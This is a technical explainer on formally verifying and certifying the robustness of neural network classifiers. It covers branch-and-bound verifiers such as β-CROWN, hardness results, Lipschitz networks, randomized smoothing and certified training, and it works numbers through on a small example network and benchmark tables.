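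When the list is empty, the verifier has proved robustness, because the two signs of each split cover every possible input. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version that has no attack and reports a violation only after fixing the sign of every ReLU. The network is then linear on the remaining region, so its minimum there is easy to compute exactly. The method is complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs, and once they are all fixed there is nothing left to approximate. The attack saves time on networks that are not robust, since one counterexample ends the search.

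The example needs only one split, on the sign of x1 − x2, the input of h2. The hand calculation in the first section used the same two cases. If x1 − x2 is at least zero, h2 no longer needs an upper line, and the linear bound becomes 1.5 + 2·x2, which is at least 0.1 in this ball. If x1 − x2 is at most zero, the bound is 1.5. Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust at ε = 0.7.

A verifier can also split the ball itself, for example into the points where x1 is above 1 and those where it is below. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input collision avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues first tested Reluplex. For an image with hundreds of pixels, splitting ReLUs is usually better.

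### How β-CROWN uses the splits

A split replaces a ReLU with a linear function and also rules out part of the ball. Ordinary bound propagation uses only the linear replacement, because it always minimizes over the whole ball. That was enough for the one-split proof, but ordinary bound propagation can fail even when no unstable ReLU remains.

Suppose the verifier splits h1 first, then h2, and reaches the subproblem where x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Here h1 is 0 and h2 is x1 − x2, so the margin is exactly 1.5 − x1 + x2. Over the whole ball, this expression has a minimum of −0.9 at (1.7, −0.7), but that point lies outside the subproblem because x1 + x2 is 1 there.

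β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds the split to the expression, multiplied by a number β that is zero or positive:

1.5 − x1 + x2 + β·(x1 + x2)

Inside the subproblem, x1 + x2 is never positive, so the extra term never raises the expression. The expression's minimum over the whole ball is therefore a lower bound on the margin in the subproblem for every such β. This minimum is β − 0.9 for β between 0 and 1, and 0.5 − 0.4·β for larger β. It is highest at β = 1, where it equals 0.1, the true minimum in the subproblem.

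Each split has its own β, and the verifier adjusts the βs together with the slopes α, using the same small steps as α-CROWN. Stopping the adjustment early gives a weaker bound, but one that is still valid. The calculation runs on graphics processors, which can handle many subproblems at once. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP in 2026, combines this calculation with several other techniques. Ladner and colleagues report that it also uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks.

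### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every true behaviour of the network but rules out some of the impossible behaviours that a relaxation allows. The inequality h2 ≤ x1 − (5/7)·x2 + 0.2 from the previous section is an example. GCP-CROWN can take such inequalities from a mixed-integer solver and use them in bound propagation. BICCOS, a later method, derives them from the search. Once the verifier has ruled out a counterexample for some combination of signs, an inequality can exclude that combination in the rest of the search.

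These methods improve the final bound on the margin, but the bounds l and u on the hidden units matter too. β-CROWN could improve them, but there are so many hidden units that existing programs compute l and u only once, at the start of the search. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to update them after each split with little computation.

In the half of the example where x1 + x2 is at most zero, before any split on h2, the best available bound on the margin is still −0.043 if x1 − x2 keeps its original range of −0.4 to 2.4. But x1 is at least 0.3 in the ball, so x2 can be at most −0.3 in this half. Likewise, x2 is at least −0.7, so x1 can be at most 0.7. In this smaller box, x1 − x2 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the ReLU of h2 is stable and the bound rises to 0.1 without a second split.

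Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It takes one short formula per input, and the verifier then recomputes the hidden bounds over the smaller box from stored linear functions. For a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a full propagation could take 10 seconds. Their other version, complete clipping, uses a multiplier like β to improve the bounds of selected hidden units directly. It gives the exact minimum for one constraint over a box, and it was more than 880 times as fast as a standard linear programming solver that stopped after ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

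The table shows the share of cases that each combination certified. The last column is an upper bound on what any verifier could certify.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained network, ε = 0.3 | 71% | 76% | 76% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained network, ε = 2/255 | 47% | 51% | 51.5% | 65% |
| CIFAR-100, competition networks | 59.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84% |
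| Tiny ImageNet, competition networks | 67.5% | 69% | 72% | 78.5% |

On the MNIST network, cutting planes closed almost the whole gap. On the CIFAR-10 network, 13.5% of the images remain undecided after both improvements.

Clipping had a much larger effect on the number of subproblems, but fewer subproblems don't always mean less time. In a benchmark on the stability of control systems, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. The total time only fell from 115 seconds to 84, because each subproblem took more work. The verifier proved the same 40 cases as before. In another benchmark, with networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer. Relaxed clipping was about a quarter faster there than no clipping.

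### Choosing where to split

The size of the search can depend on the order of the splits. In the example, splitting h2 first finishes the proof with three subproblems, counting the original one. Splitting h1 first leaves the bound at −0.043 in both halves, because all the error comes from the upper line of h2. Without clipping, the verifier then has to split both halves again, for a total of seven subproblems. In a deep network, a bad early split makes the verifier repeat the same work in every branch below it.

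BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would help. Filtered smart branching, the standard choice in α,β-CROWN, shortlists ReLUs by these estimates and then tries one split of each. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries two successive splits. This takes a lot of computation, so the method does it only near the start of the search, where a good choice saves the most work.

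Their version for Marabou compares candidate splits by counting how many other ReLUs become stable in each half. If the counts are a and b, the score is a·b / (a + b + 1), which is higher for balanced splits. A split that stabilizes five ReLUs in each half scores 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine and one scores 0.8. These counts would not help in the example, where splitting either ReLU stabilizes the other in only one half, so both score zero. A score based on the bounds would choose h2 at once. Davis and colleagues use such a score in α,β-CROWN.

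The trial splits can also produce facts that hold for the whole subproblem. If a ReLU's input is positive in both halves of a trial split, it is positive throughout the subproblem, and the verifier never needs to split that ReLU there. Davis and colleagues used this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, because CROWN's rule for choosing slopes can loosen some bounds when the range of a ReLU's input shrinks. Lookahead made both tools faster overall and, in the best case, increased the number of instances solved by 57%.

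Ren and colleagues save time by not computing a bound after every split. Along each branch of the search, the bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive. In α,β-CROWN it can also fall, but on five image networks it did so in at most 3.4% of the steps. Their method therefore fixes several ReLUs at once, checks the bound, and searches for the point where it turned positive. On 500 problems, this cut the average time by 17% to 30%, depending on the network.

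### Why the problem is hard

None of these improvements removes the exponential worst case. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is also NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP translates efficiently into it, so it is NP-complete. Verification is the opposite problem, deciding whether no counterexample exists, so it is coNP-hard.

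Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a verification question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true, and four ReLUs for each clause. Three of them each add 1/3 to the output if their part of the clause is true, and the fourth subtracts the excess when two or three parts are true. A satisfied clause therefore adds exactly 1/3 to the output, and an unsatisfied one adds nothing. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 don't help, because rounding them never lowers the output. With m clauses, the output can reach m/3 only if the formula is satisfiable, so a verifier that decides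 whether the output always stays below m/3 also solves 3-SAT.

This network has one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) had already shown, in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, that verification is coNP-hard even for such networks. Earlier proofs needed either many outputs or an unlimited number of layers. The 2024 result holds for every set of allowed inputs that contains an open region, including every L_∞, L_1 or L_2 ball with a positive radius, so the difficulty comes from the network and not from an unusually shaped input set.

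To test whether the hard networks depend on finely tuned weights that would never occur in practice, Soltanalian added random noise to every weight. The proof relies on the fact that it is NP-hard even to distinguish 3-SAT formulas that are fully satisfiable from those in which at most nine tenths of the clauses can be true at once. For a formula with m clauses, the network's largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3·m in the second, so the gap grows with m. When the weights have size at most 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 changes the verifier's correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that took polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network would therefore yield a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers consider impossible. The result concerns the worst starting networks, and Soltanalian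 does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

One algorithm verifies a network by listing every region on which the network is linear and checking each one. For a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, counting the output layer, of at most n neurons each, its running time grows as n^((ℓ−1)·d). This is polynomial if d and ℓ are fixed, but the exponent quickly becomes large, even for networks with few inputs. For a collision avoidance network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51. Branch and bound does far better on these networks because it can prove a large area safe without listing its regions. Zhou and colleagues used it to prove 139 properties of these networks in 150 seconds, with about 2.6 million subproblems in total.

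Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether an algorithm could keep d out of the exponent, with a running time that is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. They proved that the problem is W[1]-hard even with one hidden layer, which is the usual evidence that no such algorithm exists. They also proved that verifying very deep networks is NP-hard even with a single input. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they showed that the running time must be at least n^(c·d) for a fixed number of layers and n^(c·ℓ) for a fixed number of inputs, where c is some positive constant. If the hypothesis holds, the listing algorithm is close to the best possible.

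### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(c·n) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. It turned out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n·log log n / √(log n). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a refutation that an internal Claude model found independently. Both proofs were checked by computer.

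The bounds of Froese and colleagues depended on the hypothesis through the clique problem, which is to decide whether a group of people contains k who all know each other. If the hypothesis had been true, every algorithm for this problem would have had a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to k. Froese and colleagues translate the clique problem into a ReLU network with k inputs, so a much faster verifier would give a much faster clique algorithm. That translation remains valid, but there is no longer a proof that a much faster clique algorithm can't exist. The bounds could still hold, because a statement that followed from the hypothesis can be true even though the hypothesis is false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

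| Result | What it assumes | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a counterexample is NP-complete | nothing | stands |
| Verification is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output | nothing | stands |
| Random noise does not make exact verification easy | no fast randomized algorithm solves all of NP | stands |
| No algorithm keeps the number of inputs out of the exponent | W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm | stands, but this assumption no longer follows from the hypothesis |
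| Running time of at least n^(c·d) or n^(c·ℓ) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | unproved |
| Exponential time to decide whether a ReLU layer ever gives two inputs the same output | Exponential Time Hypothesis | unproved |

The new algorithm does not make verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Even in theory, the speedup may not carry over to neural networks. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same probably applies to verification, because the formula would have to represent all of the network's arithmetic bit by bit.

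All known complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that every complete verifier must. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time complete verifier exists. The P versus NP question was still open in November 2026, when Fortnow wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland*.

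## Certificates from Lipschitz bounds and from randomized smoothing

A complete verifier searches the perturbation ball case by case, which can take exponential time in the worst case. Lipschitz certificates and randomized smoothing need no such search. A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by an upper bound on how fast the margin can change, which gives a certified radius. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input and uses a formula to convert the size of the majority into a radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes these two methods as the strongest current approaches for the L_2 norm.

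### Dividing the margin by its rate of change

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L × r. If the margin function g has Lipschitz constant L in the norm that defines the ball, the margin cannot fall to zero until the input has moved at least g(x₀) / L from x₀. The decision therefore holds at every smaller distance.

The margin of the example network, g = 1.5 + h1 − h2, has four linear pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Their gradients are (0, 2), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). The dual-norm formula gives the Lipschitz constant for the L_∞ norm as the largest L_1 norm among these gradients, which is 2. The margin at (1, 0) is 1.5, so the certified radius is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, which equals the exact limit from the hand calculation. The certificate is exact here because the margin falls at its fastest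 rate all the way to the nearest counterexample. In most networks it doesn't, and the certified radius is smaller than the exact limit because one constant has to cover the whole input space.

A large network has far too many linear pieces to list, so it is much easier to find a Lipschitz constant for each layer and multiply them. When both inputs of the example move by up to r, the sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can each change by 2r, and a ReLU never enlarges a change. The last layer subtracts h2 from h1, which can double the change again. The product is 4, so the radius is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. Interval propagation gave the same limit because it also allows both sums to change by 2r at once, which no single move can do.

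In the L_2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a layer of weighted sums is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. The example's first layer, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), has spectral norm √2, and so does the final subtraction. Their product, 2, equals the true constant, so the certificate is again exactly 0.75. The product is exact here because the first matrix stretches every direction equally, including the one to which the last layer is most sensitive.

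### Layers that preserve distances

In an ordinary deep network, the product of the layer constants is usually far too large. Brau and colleagues recount that Szegedy and colleagues already computed such bounds when they discovered adversarial examples, and found very large values. Researchers therefore design the layers so that the product stays small. The usual target is a constant of 1 for every layer in the L_2 norm, which gives a constant of at most 1 for the whole list of scores. The margin is a difference of two scores and can change √2 times as fast, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, treats the same kind of certificate for general L_p norms.)

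Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm is enough to bring its constant down to 1. But if the matrix stretches some directions much less than others, the division shrinks those directions further, and the margins shrink with them. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve every L_2 distance. There are three common ways to keep a matrix orthogonal, or nearly so, during training:

- **A penalty.** Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a term to the training loss that grows as the matrix departs from orthogonality. The result is only close to orthogonal, so the constant is not strictly guaranteed.
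- **A formula.** Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. In the two-by-two case, this expression has one free number t, and the exponential is a rotation by the angle t. Training can set t to anything without breaking the constraint.
- **A restricted update.** Each training step multiplies the current orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, so the matrix never leaves the orthogonal set.

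In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used restricted updates to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They also replaced convolution, the standard layer of image networks, which turns each value into a weighted sum of its neighbours. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves L_2 distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a layer can only shift the picture and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices to mix channels. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 62%. The network also replaces ReLUs with absolute values on three quarters of its channels, because a ReLU, although it has a Lipschitz constant of 1, turns all negative values into zero and so erases the differences between them.

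A Lipschitz constant of 1 makes certificates valid, but training must also produce large margins for the certified radii to be large. A common loss penalizes every margin below √2·ε, where ε is the target radius. This threshold is 0.2 for a radius of 36/255 and 1.41 for a radius of 1.

Transformers don't fit this scheme yet. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the output's rate of change has no upper limit. Some replacements for attention have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For the same reason, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which certifies networks that assign a class to every pixel, excluded attention-based architectures.

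### A majority vote under noise

Randomized smoothing can start from any classifier, called the base classifier, and treats it as a black box. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose when every input value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues gave the first robustness guarantee for this construction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. If the base classifier gives class A to at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half, then the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere within an L_2 distance of

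σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5 and p is at least 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is at least about 2.33 and the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), is at least about 1.16. If p is 0.9, the radius is about 0.64.

The formula comes from considering what happens when the input moves from x₀ to x₀ + δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, so some points become more likely and others less. The ratio of a point's new likelihood to its old one depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. All we know about the base classifier is that class A covers at least a share p of the old cloud. In the worst case, class A covers exactly the share p where this ratio is lowest. These points form a half-space, the region behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

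For class A to cover a share p of the old cloud, this boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x₀. The move brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by the length of δ. Class A keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, which gives the formula. If δ is longer than that distance, the half-space classifier's answer changes, so no method based only on p can certify a larger radius.

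The randomized smoothing certificate is also a Lipschitz certificate. As Cohen and colleagues note, later work showed that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ in the L_2 norm. Φ⁻¹(p) is zero where the vote is tied, so it serves as the margin, and dividing it by 1/σ gives the radius. The noise guarantees this constant for any base classifier.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. For the example network at (1, 0) with σ = 0.5, the network assigns class A to about 94.6% of the noisy copies, which certifies an L_2 radius of 0.80. The network is robust only up to 0.75. At (1, −0.78), which is within that certified radius, the network returns class B, while its smoothed version returns class A with about 54% of the vote. Anyone relying on the certificate has to classify inputs by the vote rather than by the network's output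 on the input alone.

### Estimating the vote

For a real network nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count the votes for that class. It uses the count to calculate a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. The procedure returns a radius if this bound is above one half and abstains otherwise. With σ = 0.5, about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes are enough for the radius of 1.16.

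Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all n copies get the same class and the allowed failure probability is α, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. A radius of 4σ would take about 220,000 copies, and 5σ about 24 million.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Prediction alone needs fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the class the smoothed classifier assigns, but can make the program abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie.

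### Removing the noise first

An ordinary classifier does badly on such noisy images. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L_2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images and reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof stays the same because the two together are another base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise in steps, each with a different amount of noise. The method finds the step that matches σ, rescales the noisy image to fit, and removes all the noise in a single pass.

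Generating an image from scratch takes hundreds of denoising passes, but the classifier was more accurate after one pass than after several. Carlini and colleagues suspect that each further pass adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that extra passes also make the result more variable. Without training any model, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. Their lead disappeared at large radii; at a radius of 3, they certified 13.1%, while the best earlier method certified 23.4%.

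A denoised image still differs from the original, and the difference grows with the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, adjusted the noise on each training image to make the denoised image as hard as possible to classify, then trained the classifier on these denoised images. They certified 64% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1 and 29% at a radius of 3, compared with 59% and 22% for a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images. They tested only 100 images, so the gain at a radius of 1 is five images.

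The choice of σ is also a compromise, because a larger σ can certify larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 with ready-made models and 10,000 noisy copies per image. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 87% of the images and certified 57% at a radius of 0.5. It certified none at a radius of 1, because 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.2σ, or 0.8. At σ = 1, it certified 19% at a radius of 1 but was right on only 48% of the images.

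Sun and colleagues therefore use another smoothed model to choose σ for each input. The certificate holds only where this choice provably stays the same, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their failure probabilities are added together. The proofs are also formalized in the proof checker Lean. On ImageNet, the method certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at a radius of 1, about five and seven percentage points more than the best earlier method that adapts the noise to the input. A ready-made classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at both radii, with 64.4% and 52.4%, but it certified nothing at a radius of 2, where the adaptive method certified 17%.

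### Why smoothing struggles with the L_∞ norm

An L_∞ ball of radius ε contains points at an L_2 distance of ε·√d from its centre, where d is the number of inputs. An L_2 radius of R therefore guarantees only an L_∞ radius of R/√d. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so √d is about 388. For such a picture, an L_2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an L_∞ radius of only 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. An L_∞ radius of 8/255 would require an L_2 radius of about 12. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies would require σ to be above 3, more than three times the full range from black to white.

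Other kinds of noise don't remove the obstacle. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider a base classifier that depends only on the sum of its inputs. Independent noise mostly cancels in this sum and changes it by about σ·√d. Moving every input by ε in the same direction changes the sum by ε·d, so an ε of a few times σ/√d can overturn the vote. A method that must work for every base classifier therefore can't certify a larger ε. At p = 0.99 in a two-class problem, their bound allows at most a threefold improvement over Gaussian noise.

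*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar limit without assuming independence. Any noise distribution that certifies a fixed L_∞ radius for all base classifiers must have a standard deviation that grows as √d on 99% of the pixels, so when d is large enough the noise obscures the image.

However, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Averaging four-by-four blocks of pixels shrinks a picture from 224 pixels wide to 56 and divides the noise by four. If the larger picture contains no extra detail, σ can therefore be four times as large, which exactly offsets the growth of √d. The limits also apply only to methods that use nothing about the base classifier except its vote under one kind of noise. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective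 of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling, which uses a second noise distribution and can certify L_2 radii that grow as √d for suitable classifiers.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that L_2 certificates have a dimension problem too, and cites an upper bound on the radius with a factor of 5/√d. But this factor multiplies the radius of a ball that contains a share of about p of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that ball grows as σ·√d, so the bound stays near 5σ in high dimensions. This is above the 3.8σ that 100,000 copies can certify in the first place. (The next section turns to training methods designed for the L_∞ norm.)

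### How much each approach certifies

The table lists the strongest L_2 results of 2025 and 2026 alongside those of Carlini and colleagues. LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic. The other methods use randomized smoothing, and their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence per image.

| Method | Dataset | Certified accuracy at each L_2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81.7% at 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28, 55.8% at 0.42 |
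| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 41.2% at 0.14, 22.4% at 1 |
| Adversarial denoising errors, Hedayatnia and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 69.6% at 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5, 46.6% at 1 |
| Adversarial denoising errors, Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1, 40% at 2 |
| Noise chosen per input, Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 57.5% at 0.25, 45.3% at 0.5, 34.2% at 0.75 |
| Noise chosen per input, Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | 60.6% at 0.5, 48.0% at 1, 17.0% at 2 |
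| Diffusion denoising, Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 79.3% at 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5, 35.5% at 1 |
| Diffusion denoising, Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet | 71.1% at 0.5, 54.3% at 1, 29.5% at 2 |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies about a third as many images as the best smoothed classifier, using a separate model trained for that radius. Smoothing is ahead on CIFAR-10 too. The 2022 smoothed classifier certified more images at a radius of 0.5 than LipNeXt did at 0.42, though it also benefited from pretraining on a much larger collection of photographs.

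LipNeXt raised the best ImageNet result among Lipschitz networks from 14.2% to 22.4% at a radius of 1. At a radius of 0.14 the gain was much smaller, since an earlier network with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7% using generated training images.

Cohen and colleagues argue for smoothing because it works with networks of any size and design. It also turns certifying robustness into the familiar task of classifying noisy images, so better classifiers and denoisers directly improve the certificates. In 2019 they objected that Lipschitz bounds are very loose on expressive networks. Orthogonal layers largely fix this problem, but they make networks less accurate. The largest LipNeXt model classifies 57% of ImageNet correctly, while the ready-made classifier that Carlini and colleagues used reaches 88.6%, or 82.8% when smoothed with the least noise.

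Brau and colleagues favour Lipschitz networks because one run of the network yields both the answer and an exact guarantee, which suits systems that must react in real time. Smoothing takes thousands of runs. Hu and colleagues add that this amount of computation has limited most tests of smoothing to 1,000 images or fewer. They also consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unacceptable where security is critical, and object that lowering it takes many more noisy copies of each image.

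Under the formula α^(1/n), reducing the failure probability α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same maximum radius. With 100,000 copies, the same reduction lowers the maximum radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy barely depends on α. But no finite number of copies brings the failure probability to zero.

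## Training for certification, and how much has been certified

How much a verifier can prove for L_∞ balls depends heavily on how the network was trained. In Le and Cao's study, ordinarily trained MNIST networks were certifiable on about half of the test images at a radius of 0.007. Networks trained for certification reach about 94% at a radius of 0.3, more than forty times as large.

### Why ordinary training leaves little to certify

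Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins of the correct class over the other classes. With two classes it is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the margin of the correct class. If A is the correct class at (1, 0), the example network has a margin of 1.5 there and a loss of 0.20.

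Compare it with a network that has a single hidden unit and the margin

g = −0.5 + 2·ReLU(x2 + 1).

At (1, 0) this network also has a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20, and is also robust at every L_∞ radius below 0.75. But interval bounds certify it up to 0.75, twice the radius they certify for the original network. At a radius of 0.7, x2 + 1 lies between 0.3 and 1.7, so g is at least 0.1, which is the true minimum. For the original network, the interval lower bound on g at this radius is −0.9. The ordinary loss is the same for both networks, so ordinary training does not favour the one that is easier to certify. In a large network, ordinary training typically leaves many unstable ReLUs and very loose bounds, and a complete verifier runs out of time.

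Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst version an attack can find in its ball. This makes networks much harder to attack, but often barely easier to certify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested such networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and with a verifier limited to ten minutes per image. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the network classified 73% of the test images correctly under attack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500. At 8/255, the figures were 42% and zero. When networks of the same design were trained for certification, the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255.

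The adversarially trained network for TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 colour photographs in 200 classes, did better, at 17.4%. The difference could be due to its smaller radius of 1/255 or to the heavier penalty on large weights during its training.

### The robust loss

The robust loss at a training image is the largest loss anywhere in its ball. Ideally, training would minimize the average robust loss, but computing the loss exactly for each image is as hard as complete verification, and it would have to be done many times for tens of thousands of images. Training methods therefore estimate it. An attack gives a lower bound on the robust loss because it evaluates the loss at a point in the ball, while a bound on the margin gives an upper bound.

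In the original example at ε = 0.7, the smallest margin is 0.1, so the robust loss is 0.64. An attack that reaches (1.7, −0.7) gives exactly this loss. The interval bound on the margin is −0.9, which gives an interval loss of 1.24. Training can reduce the interval loss by raising the true margins or by tightening the intervals. The single-unit network has an interval loss of 0.64, so this loss favours the network that is easier to certify.

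Sven Gowal and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks can learn from interval bounds when the radius starts at zero and increases over many passes through the data, while the training objective gradually places more emphasis on the interval loss and less on the ordinary loss. In an untrained network, the intervals widen at every layer, so the loss at the full radius is too large to guide training well. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened this gradual increase in 2021 by starting from smaller random weights and penalizing intervals that grow from layer to layer.

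### Why looser bounds can train better

Researchers have mostly found that training on tighter bounds gives worse results than training on intervals, even though intervals are the loosest bounds in common use. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation by Nikola Jovanović and colleagues that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimize.

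CROWN's rule for choosing slopes can make its bounds jump. For a ReLU whose input ranges from about −1 to 1, a tiny change in one weight can switch the slope of the lower line from 1 to 0. This moves the line's lowest value from −1 to 0, while the interval bound hardly moves. Training adjusts the weights based on a calculation of which small changes reduce the loss, and such jumps make that calculation misleading.

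Yuhao Mao and colleagues found in 2024 that interval bounds also become tighter on networks trained with them. A bound that is loose on an arbitrary network can be nearly exact on a network trained with it, as in the single-unit example.

Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, a compromise that computes intervals for the hidden layers and uses CROWN's linear bounds only for the final margin. It can shift back to pure intervals as the radius grows. When Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned CROWN-IBP and pure interval training on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP certified up to 60.9% of images at a radius of 2/255, compared with 56.0% for pure intervals. At 8/255, pure intervals were slightly ahead, with 35.4% against 34.4%. Their tuning kept more of the tighter bound at the small radius and almost none at the large one. So loose bounds do not always have the advantage, at least over a hybrid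 that still uses intervals in the hidden layers.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

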